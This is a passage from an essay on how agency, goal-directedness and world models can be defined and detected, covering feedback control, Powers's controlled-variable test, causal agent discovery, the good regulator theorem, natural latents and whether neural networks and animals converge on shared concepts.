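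In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything they had written. According to Nahas, they also extended purposeful behaviour to passive objects such as a compass needle. This made Taylor's worry more pressing, because a needle that swings back to north when pushed aside is a poor candidate for an agent. Israel Scheffler, another critic, added the problem of the missing goal. A cat can wait all night outside a hole with no mouse in it, so its waiting can't be a response to signals from a mouse.

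Nahas concludes that a goal must belong to an agent, so feedback cannot explain what an agent is. This resembles the regress argument for the self-maintenance view. But Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, found that both critics and defenders had largely taken the concept of feedback for granted. Before asking whether feedback is enough for agency, we need a way to tell when a system is controlling something.

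### Testing for a controlled variable

William Powers, an engineer who turned to psychology, developed a test meant to settle arguments about inner purposes by measurement (Powers, 1978). The experimenter guesses which variable the system controls, disturbs that variable, and compares how much it changes with how much it should change if nothing is controlling it.

Suppose that someone opens a window in winter in a room at 20°C. Given the weather, the walls and what the heater is putting out at that moment, the room should cool by 6 degrees. It cools by 0.5. Something has cancelled 5.5 degrees, or about 92% of the disturbance. If the heater adds *G* degrees of warmth for every degree by which the room is too cold, the remaining error *x* is the disturbance minus the correction:

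$$x = 6 - Gx, \qquad x = \frac{6}{1+G}$$

An error of 0.5 degrees means *G* is 11. An on/off thermostat gets a similar result by keeping the heater on for more of each hour.

So far the experimenter knows only that something opposed the cooling. It could have been the neighbours turning up their radiators. The experimenter therefore blocks the system's sensing next, for example by putting the thermostat's sensor in a small box kept at 20°C. If the thermostat was responsible, the heater will carry on as before and the room will cool by the full 6 degrees. If the room still cools by only 0.5 degrees, something other than the thermostat kept it warm.

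The test can also separate two variables that usually change together. If the candle under the thermostat keeps the metal strip 5 degrees warmer than the room, the heater will stay off until the room cools to about 15°C, and will then keep it there. The strip stays near 20°C while the room's temperature changes by 5 degrees, so the thermostat controls the strip's temperature rather than the room's. Powers argued that control systems in general control what they sense, and vary their actions as much as they need to.

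His experiments with people illustrate this. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes how participants used a joystick to hold a cursor in place. If a disturbance also moves the cursor, the cursor's position is the sum of the two effects:

$$\text{cursor} = \text{joystick} + \text{disturbance}$$

To keep the cursor at zero, a participant has to move the joystick so that it almost exactly cancels the disturbance. The joystick then moves a lot while the cursor hardly moves. Powers's theory therefore predicts no reliable statistical relationship between what the participant sees and what they do. Searching for agents by measuring the mutual information between a system's inputs and outputs could miss very good controllers, because theirs would be almost zero.

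### Why a ball in a bowl controls nothing

A steady sideways push of a tenth of a newton, roughly the weight of two sheets of paper, would make a 100-gram ball roll away across a smooth, level table. In a round bowl with a radius of 20 centimetres, the same push would move the ball about 2 centimetres from the centre, where it would settle until the pushing stopped and then roll back. Compared with the ball on the table, the ball in the bowl seems to resist the disturbance.

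But we should compare the ball's movement with what we would expect in the bowl, not on the table. Given the ball's weight and the bowl's shape, the push should move the ball 2 centimetres, and it does, so nothing has cancelled any of the expected change. The energy that brings the ball back also came from the push, whereas the heater has its own supply. The compass needle is like the ball in both respects.

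The expectation must leave out the suspected link from sensing to acting, because a physicist who included the thermostat's wiring in the calculation would also have predicted a drop of 0.5 degrees. The experimenter can cut this link in the thermostat without changing the heater or the walls. The ball has no sensor, and gravity pushes it back directly. We couldn't remove this effect without changing the ball's weight or the bowl.

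Powers's test answers much of Taylor's complaint about goals by measuring a system's goal instead of guessing it. But it does so by looking for a mechanism inside the system, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had deliberately left out of their method. The test also makes the thermostat an agent only if controlling something is enough for agency.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues think that more is needed. *Discovering Agents* (2022) starts from the idea that an agent acts as it does because it "expects" a certain outcome. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) had similarly defined purposive action as action determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. An agent that acts on its expectations would act differently if it "knew" that its actions had different results. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their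 policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues change the rule that links actions to their results, which is the last step of the sensing and acting loop. Opening a window changes the state of the environment but not this rule, because turning on the heater still warms the room.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips and ends up on the opposite side with a probability of 0.25. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it can find the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when it is on the left:

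$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

When the mouse tries to go left, it succeeds only 30% of the time. The experimenters could instead usually put the cheese on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it was trying to avoid.

| Chance of not slipping | Chance that cheese is on the right | Success if it tries right | Success if it tries left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
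| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that is after the cheese should turn left in the two middle cases, provided it knows about the change, perhaps from many trials under the new arrangement. If the experimenters secretly move the cheese once, even a very clever mouse will go right. The change must also be big enough to matter. With a probability of 0.6 that the cheese is on the right, trying to go right still works 55% of the time, so a mouse that keeps going right may have no reason to change.

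Similar interventions show what the mouse wants. If it gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it has no reason to consider the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that labels each variable in a causal model as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available action. Real mice don't always do this, so an experimenter would have to look for a partial shift in their choices rather than a complete switch.

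A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could. But it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They think Orseau and colleagues' test could misclassify the rock because it considers only what a system actually does. That test also gets little evidence from a single choice between left and right, since describing the choice takes only one bit and no goal can shorten that description by much.

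### The thermostat and its designer

The thermostat passes Powers's test for agency but fails this one. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the wiring alone. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches on the cooler, which makes the room colder, so the cooler stays on. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. The thermostat *together with the process that designed it* therefore does adapt, and counts as an agent.

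Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Engineers might train a program to steer a simulated car and then freeze its policy. If somebody then swaps left and right on the steering wheel, the program will drive off the road. Retraining it with the swapped wheel would produce a policy that works. The training process therefore counts as an agent, but the trained policy generally does not.

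Kenton and colleagues regard this as an important insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. As a claim about why a thermostat suits its task, it is a discovery, or at least a precise and testable version of Dretske's view that the installer did the relevant thinking. It also gives a sensible account of *E. coli*. If the cells' attraction to alpha-methylaspartate became harmful enough, natural selection might eliminate it over many generations, but this would be an adaptation by the lineage rather than by any individual cell.

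However, this definition doesn't match what most people mean by an agent, whether or not we count the process that created a system as part of it. Suppose a plumber picks a rock to block a pipe. The plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock together with the process that put it there passes the test, just as the thermostat does. Including the creation process therefore removes the difference between a thermostat and a well-chosen rock, which Powers's test preserves. Excluding it means that a chess program with a frozen policy isn't an agent, even while it is beating the world champion. It seems better to say that the definition locates where adaptation happens.

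The word "generally" also matters, because a frozen policy can include a way of learning. A program might try turning the wheel both ways, remember which way the car went, and steer accordingly, without any change to its underlying numbers. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of "functional agency" on Kenton and colleagues' definition and allows for this kind of learning. The account requires a system to produce actions directed at an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes.

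Miehling and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They say a thermostat does not adapt, while a language model adapts to earlier parts of a conversation without changing its internal parameters. A robotic gripper may go further and update its parameters after a failed grasp, and people can reconsider their whole approach to a problem. Whether the language model has changed its policy or followed a fixed one that takes the conversation into account depends on how we choose to describe it, as with Kagan and colleagues' classes.

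### Two ways to write the same model

That choice creates a problem for the algorithm. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, point out that the algorithm's verdict can depend on how someone writes down a causal model. Kenton and colleagues divide variables into ordinary ones, such as where the mouse ends up, and "mechanisms", such as the rule that determines where the cheese will be, but they don't define what makes something a mechanism.

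Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and always runs towards it. If we treat the cheese's location as a mechanism, the mouse changes its decision rule whenever the cheese moves. If we treat the location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, the mouse always follows one rule, "go to the cheese". The algorithm finds an agent in the first model but not in the second, although the mouse behaves the same way in both.

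MacDermott and colleagues offer a score instead, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of skill. With *π* for the system's actual policy, Π<sub>U</sub> for this set of predictions and *n* for the number of options at each decision *D*, the score is:

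$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{inputs}) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

Suppose the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction in the set also gives it an 80% chance of doing so. The natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction assigns to each of the mouse's choices averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and one that chooses at random gets zero. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the score measures how strongly the cheese governs its behaviour, in either direction. Any system scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

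MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that has to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they made the agent choose more of its moves at random, its score fell towards zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to two, the best policy's score for the goal of reaching it fell from 37.8 to 21.4. More policies reach the larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it.

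In another version of the measure, the researchers search for the goal that best predicts the behaviour instead of specifying one. That score fell only slightly, from 34.3 to 32.1, when the target grew from one square to two. The best policy always headed for the nearest part of the target, so it looked like a determined attempt to reach that part. This version could be useful for a system whose goals nobody knows, although researchers would still have to list the variables that the goal might concern.

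The choice of variables can make the score meaningless. If we allow goals that concern a system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum, since we can say that its goal is to do what it does. This resembles McGregor and colleagues' result about deterministic policies. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only goals about other things, such as the agent's position on the grid. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions. A thermostat that chooses between on and off once a minute could score up to 0.69 in a minute and about 42 in an hour, so a high total may only mean that someone watched for longer.

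Another weakness is that the score reflects behaviour only in the circumstances the researchers consider. Suppose we treat the rock's size as a "decision" among ten possible sizes, only one of which fits the pipe. The rock always has that size, so it gets the maximum score for blocking the water, and the score fails to exclude the accident that Kenton and colleagues wanted to exclude. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might separate real goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. For the rock, this would mean widening the pipe and checking whether the rock's size changes.

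## Whether agents must model their world, and whether their models agree

The mouse on the icy floor should turn left when the ice becomes slippery enough, but to do that it must know how slippery the ice is. It needs a world model, which is information from which the effects of its actions can be predicted. People have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether every capable agent needs one. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, points out in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) that biologists always describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and using it to make decisions, even though their own models of the cell are simple dynamical ones.

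Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved that a good regulator must model the system it regulates. A regulator, in their sense, is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances. A brain that keeps its owner alive is a regulator, so they expected their theorem to be the basis of a "theoretical neurology". If they are right, two agents in the same world will both have models of it. That would help them recognise one another only if the models were similar, which is a separate question.

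### Machines that seem to manage without one

James Watt's steam governor is a well-known counterexample. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each of which ends in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows down. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), describes the arms with a single equation:

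$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Here θ is the angle of the arms, ω is the engine's speed, *n* depends on the gearing, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is friction. The angle affects the speed through the valve while the speed affects the angle, and the governor never takes a measurement and calculates a correction.

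Van Gelder concluded that the angle of the governor's arms doesn't represent the engine's speed. This is debatable, because engineers connected the arms to the valve precisely because their angle varies with the speed. But even if the angle does represent the speed, it is not a world model, because it carries no information about what the valve does. If someone reversed the valve, so that rising arms let in more steam, the governor would make the engine run faster and faster.

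Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles* (1984) describes even simpler imaginary machines, including one much like the wheeled robot that seems to want to reach a lamp. Each of its two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, so a lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster and the vehicle swings towards the lamp.

Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. One part of its control system drove it towards things that looked like tables, and another lined it up with things that looked like cans. Neither part sent messages to the arm. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. The state of the world coordinated the parts, so Herbert didn't need a plan or a map. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues,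 2025) summarises Brooks's view as the claim that the world is its own best model.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In Conant and Ashby's proof, an event *S* happens in the system, the regulator responds with an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. Regulation is successful when the entropy of *Z* is as low as possible, which means that the outcome is as predictable as possible. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives an example with three equally likely events:

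| Action | Outcome after *s*₁ | Outcome after *s*₂ | Outcome after *s*₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r*₁ | *z*₁ | *z*₂ | *z*₃ |
| *r*₂ | *z*₃ | *z*₁ | *z*₂ |
| *r*₃ | *z*₂ | *z*₁ | *z*₁ |

Suppose a regulator responds to *s*₂ with *r*₂ and to *s*₃ with *r*₃, but tosses a coin to choose between *r*₁ and *r*₂ when *s*₁ happens. The outcome is *z*₁ five times out of six and *z*₃ otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose *r*₁ after *s*₁, the outcome would always be *z*₁ and the entropy would be zero. In general, whenever a regulator gets two different outcomes from the same event, it can lower the entropy by always producing the one that is already more common overall.

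A regulator could still toss a coin between *r*₂ and *r*₃ after *s*₂, since both lead to *z*₁. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Once they exclude it, each event leads to exactly one action, so the action is a function of the event:

$$R = h(S)$$

The theorem's "model" is only this function, which may even be constant. If one action produces the same outcome whatever happens, a regulator that always takes it is optimal, although its behaviour carries no information about the system. The definition of success is also odd. In an example Harwood repeats, a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F would count as an excellent regulator because the temperature is so predictable.

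Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. This is easy to repair, because the simplest optimal regulator still acts as a function of the state when it sees only data from which the state could be worked out. But this shows only that it behaves *like* a regulator that first works out the state and then acts on it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also drops the assumption that the event and the action fully determine the outcome.

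Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to the causes of errors. A cow has both kinds. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat. But if icy air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold and its blood gets *warmer*, without cooling first. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some error must occur before the regulator can respond. Thermostats and governors regulate by error. The theorem still covers them, but in a weaker sense of "model".

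### When storing a model pays

Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator would have to store a model. Suppose a hiker can study a map in the morning but can't take it with her. At noon someone will tell her where to go. If she knew the destination in advance, she could memorise only a few turns. Since she doesn't, she has to remember whatever could matter for any destination she might be given.

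In general, a regulator receives some data *X*, keeps a summary *M*, and later learns which task it faces. Wentworth assumes that it must act optimally, that it stores as little information as possible, and that the possible tasks are varied enough. "Varied enough" means that whenever two sets of data would justify different beliefs about the system, the best action differs for at least one task. *M* must then distinguish between two sets of data exactly when they justify different beliefs:

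$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid X = x) = P(S \mid X = x')$$

The summary therefore contains the whole probability distribution over the state of the system, in some encoded form. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. It also suggests why Herbert could do without a model. Herbert had only one task, and its sensors could supply what it needed when it needed it.

### Attributed beliefs

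Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead ask when an observer can *interpret* a regulator as having a model. For example, suppose a thermostat controls the heater in a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. We want the room to stay between 19°C and 21°C. The *good set* consists of every combination of thermostat state and room temperature that meets this requirement.

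Some of these combinations lead to failure. If the heater is on and the room is already at 21°C, it will be at 22°C a minute later. But with the thermostat table given earlier, which switches the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C, four combinations form a loop:

$$(\text{on},19) \to (\text{on},20) \to (\text{off},21) \to (\text{off},20) \to (\text{on},19)$$

Virgo and colleagues call a set like this a *regulating set*. It isn't empty, it lies inside the good set, and the system never leaves it. They define a good regulator as one for which such a set exists.

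The observer can now read off what the thermostat "believes". In each thermostat state *x*, it believes that the room is at one of the temperatures *y* that go with *x* in the regulating set *R*:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19°C or 20°C when the heater is on, and at 20°C or 21°C when the heater is off. These beliefs also change sensibly. Someone who knew that the room was at 19°C or 20°C with the heater on would expect 20°C or 21°C a minute later. If they then read 21°C, they would know the exact temperature. At that reading, the thermostat switches the heater off and believes only that the room is at 20°C or 21°C, which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting.

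The construction provably always works in the deterministic setting, so every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of the environment it regulates. The regulator doesn't need to observe all of its environment, and it can regulate its own body. An animal that keeps its blood at a steady temperature can therefore be interpreted as having beliefs about the weather.

However, the same is true of a doorstop. It has only one state, so its attributed belief is always that the world is in some state where the door stays open. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with each clue. The thermostat is in between, since its attributed beliefs change but it has only two of them. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and without one the theorem can't settle the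 argument about Herbert.

The observer also has to choose where the system ends, what it is trying to do and which regulating set to use. As with the intentional stance, the interpretation isn't arbitrary, but because it depends on these choices, the theorem establishes only how we may describe a regulator and leaves open what the regulator contains.

### Recovering a model from choices

Richens and colleagues leave the observer much less room. They consider agents that can take on many different goals, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as either fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance possible.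 They prove that anyone who knows how such an agent responds to different goals can work out what its actions do. If *p* is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on half of all pushes and closes again after each attempt. The agent can either push first, and then succeed if the door opens at most *k* times in 25 further attempts, or wait first, and then succeed if it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent waits if *k* is 5, because the door will almost certainly open more than five times, and pushes if *k* is 20. A perfect agent switches from waiting to pushing when *k* is 12 or 13, so we can infer that the door opens on about half of all pushes.

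Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the opening move adds one, so 25 attempts make a depth of 51. With *p* = 0.5 and no avoidable failures (δ = 0), the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{50 \times 1}} = 0.1$$

Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could would give an error of at most 0.14. Rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened on one push in a hundred, the error could be as large as 0.02, so the agent might act as though the door never opened.

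The result is different for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If pushing and pulling opened the door equally often, either choice would be optimal whether they worked 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

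This removes most of the conflict with the examples that seem to lack models. The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many multi-step goals, as people can. The governor has one goal and responds to the present speed. Herbert had a longer task, but only one. An engineer who wanted Herbert to fetch a can from the kitchen on Monday and a stapler from the third floor on Tuesday would have to give the robot a lot of information about the building, in some form.

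Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But the agents planned with explicit models they had learned, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model but doesn't test whether agents built without one acquire one.

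An agent may also "contain" a world model, in the sense that the information is in its policy, without ever consulting it. A giant table like Block's conversation machine, listing the right action for every goal and history, would contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses the model or what the agent knows. Still, they recover the real effects of actions, which is more than Virgo and colleagues' interpretations of a doorstop provide.

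### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The new result covers agents that randomise only if their failure rate is below one half. An agent that answered every bet by tossing a coin would still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but we could learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker. For the sticky door with 25 attempts and no avoidable failures, the error can be up to about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

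Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent could wander at random until it had pushed the door 25 times, without ever noticing the door. It would need intelligence only to choose the right bet at the start, which requires knowing how often the door opens.

Cifuentes explains that this happens because the goals refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result would not hold, because a completely blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations. An agent with limited senses, whose goals concern only what it can sense, may therefore have no model of the states that another agent would consider important.

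Both theorems start with a list of states and with goals described in terms of those states. To make the bets about the door, the questioner has to decide that "open" and "closed" are the states that matter, and the agent has to understand the question. A different agent might divide the same scene by draughts and smells. Its model could be just as accurate without having a state that corresponds to an open door. The theorems show that general agents have information about their world, but we need other evidence to decide whether they divide it into the same states.

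### Are useful ideas scarce?

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave an early argument that different agents' models would agree. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he expected humans and aliens to be able to converse because all problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials. He thought that any mind that evolves will try simple ideas before complicated ones, and that very few simple ideas work.

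His evidence came from an experiment with Turing machines, which are minimal computers that follow a short list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand possible machines in order. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most of the others soon began repeating the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one longer, which is a form of counting. Machines that counted in a very different way would have to be much more complicated, so a search would find ordinary counting first.

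Minsky also points out how hard it is to change arithmetic slightly. If we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once we have repaired everything else, we have only renamed the numbers. If we instead treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 must equal 0 and 4 + 5 must equal 3, which makes the system useless for keeping track of sheep.

He suspected that the same was true of objects, causes and goals. If a scene has 50 features, there are about a quadrillion combinations of them, and an animal that remembered whole scenes would never meet the same one twice. Dividing scenes into objects lets the animal learn from experience, because some groups of features stay together while others change.

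This is a good reason to expect aliens to have *some* concept of an object, but we can't infer from it which objects they would pick out. The search is direct evidence only about counting. What counts as simple also depends partly on the programming language, which may matter a lot for machines with only a few rules. Minsky calls his own arguments very weak and adds that they may apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, when it is still concerned with survival and control of the physical world.

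### Variables that survive translation

Wentworth and David Lorell have looked for conditions under which a concept *must* translate. In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025), they imagine two agents who make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. In the simplest case, the observations have two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

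$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The first condition means Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so once we know Λ, we can learn nothing more about one part from the other. The second means we could work out Λ from either part alone.

For example, suppose 1,000 flips of a bent coin are divided into two halves. The coin's bias comes close to meeting both conditions. We can estimate it from either half to within about four or five percentage points, and if we already know the bias, we learn nothing about the second half by looking at the first. But the exact number of heads in the first half is not a natural latent, because we can't work it out from the second half.

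Suppose that Alice's variable can be worked out from either part, and that Bob's accounts for everything the parts have in common. Once we fix Bob's variable, the two parts are independent, so the values of Alice's variable worked out from each part are independent too. But those values always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's variable also fixes Alice's. If both variables meet both conditions, each agent can translate the other's variable exactly. For example, Alice may think of the coin's bias and Bob of the odds, which are the same concept in different notation. Wentworth and Lorell show that the translation still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

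The argument is convincing for agents who already have a lot in common. Alice and Bob observe the same things, expect the same results and divide their observations into the same parts. If Bob senses only magnetic fields, he and Alice may have no shared *X*₁ and *X*₂ to start from. We also can't learn from the theorem how many natural latents the world contains. There are probably many in physics and biology, since a single hair, feather or drop of blood is often enough to identify an animal's species. It is less clear that "elegant" or "unfair" would meet the conditions.

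### Convergence between neural networks

We can use artificial neural networks to test whether different learners arrive at similar representations. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and usually places similar items close together. We can check whether the same items are neighbours in two networks, even though we can't compare the networks' numbers directly.

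Huh, Cheung and colleagues started the current debate with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. They gave about a thousand Wikipedia pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the best score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues asked whether such a score meant strong agreement obscured by noise, or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

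*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for convergence. Its method learns to translate one text model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. The translation makes the results statistically similar to the second model's embeddings, preserves the distances between items, and returns each item to roughly where it started when translated back. This is a bit like aligning two unlabelled maps of the same country by matching the coastlines and the spacing of the towns. For some pairs of models, the translated embedding was close enough to pick out the right text from more than 8,000 candidates almost every time. This would be impossible if the two models had arranged their texts in unrelated ways.

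Two papers from 2026 found weaker evidence of convergence between pictures and text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. Correcting for this removed most of the convergence in overall structure, but networks still tended to agree about which items were neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues) found that even this agreement dropped substantially with millions of items instead of a thousand. Among a thousand pictures, a spaniel's nearest neighbour may be any other dog, but among millions it will probably be another spaniel, so the networks have to agree about much finer details.

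These results support convergence on broad categories more than on fine distinctions. They are also limited as evidence about unfamiliar agents, because the networks learned from things that people wrote, photographed and captioned. Two text models may agree because the world has a certain structure, or because both learned from millions of human writers who share the same concepts. To separate these explanations, we would need learners whose data didn't depend on what people thought was worth recording.

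### One wood, many worlds

Animals' senses often differ far more than the inputs of two text models. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, made up of the things it can sense and act on. His most famous example, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), is a tick waiting on a branch. When it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, it lets go. If it lands on something hairy, it crawls until it finds a bare patch, and if the patch is warm, it bores in and drinks. The tick doesn't respond to anything else in the wood, including the colours and birdsong a walker would notice.

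The tick and the walker have different worlds, but a biologist could easily explain the tick's world to human readers. (Donald Davidson argued that we couldn't make sense of a conceptual scheme that nobody could translate.) The walker would also understand why the tick's cues go together, since smell, hair and warmth are all signs of a mammal. "Mammal" is therefore a plausible natural latent. The tick need not have the concept, because it responds to one cue after another, and nothing in its behaviour requires a state that stands for what the cues have in common.

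The psychologist Donald Hoffman goes further than Uexküll. His interface theory compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide what happens in the circuits. Fields, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Conscious agent networks*, cite simulations of evolution in which organisms that perceived only what affected their fitness outcompeted organisms that perceived the true structure of their environment. They conclude that objects, and even space and time, may bear no law-like relation to the world as it is. Many vision scientists disagree and think perception is useful because it is mostly accurate.

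A small example shows how accuracy can be a disadvantage. Suppose that a territory has 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of water, all equally likely. Too little and too much water are both bad, so a territory with 2 or 3 units is worth four points, and a territory with 1 or 4 units is worth one point. An animal can tell apart only two kinds of territory, and it has to choose between two territories picked at random.

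| How the animal sorts territories | Average score if moderate amounts are best | Average score if more is always better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By amount: 1–2 or 3–4 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| By original value: 2–3 or 1 and 4 | 3.25 | 2.50 |

The first column of scores favours Hoffman. Sorting by amount preserves the real order of the territories but doesn't help the animal to choose. In the second column, the animal's needs have changed, perhaps because of a drought, and each unit of water is now worth one point. Sorting by amount now works better, because the other animal's categories mix the best territory with the worst. (An animal that could tell all four amounts apart would do at least as well as either in both cases.)

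Hoffman's conclusion is therefore most plausible for creatures with few and fixed needs. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues similarly found that accurate perception became more advantageous in simulations as agents had more goals to serve with the same senses. This fits the results of Wentworth and of Richens and colleagues, in which having many possible tasks forces an agent to keep information about the world.

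Two agents could share concepts even if both perceived the world inaccurately. Two species that needed the same moderate amount of water could evolve the same two categories, however badly those categories matched the real amounts, and they would easily understand each other's choice of territory. A species that did best with as much water as possible would sort the same territories differently, even if its eyes were just like theirs.

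## Whether an agent could have concepts that others cannot translate

A species that wants as much water as possible could easily learn how a species with moderate needs sorts territories, because both sort by a quantity they can detect. But a translator who knows nothing about a speaker's needs or categories can rely only on behaviour. The philosopher W. V. Quine called this situation *radical translation* in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit". Later she asks "Gavagai?" herself, and people agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree when there isn't one.

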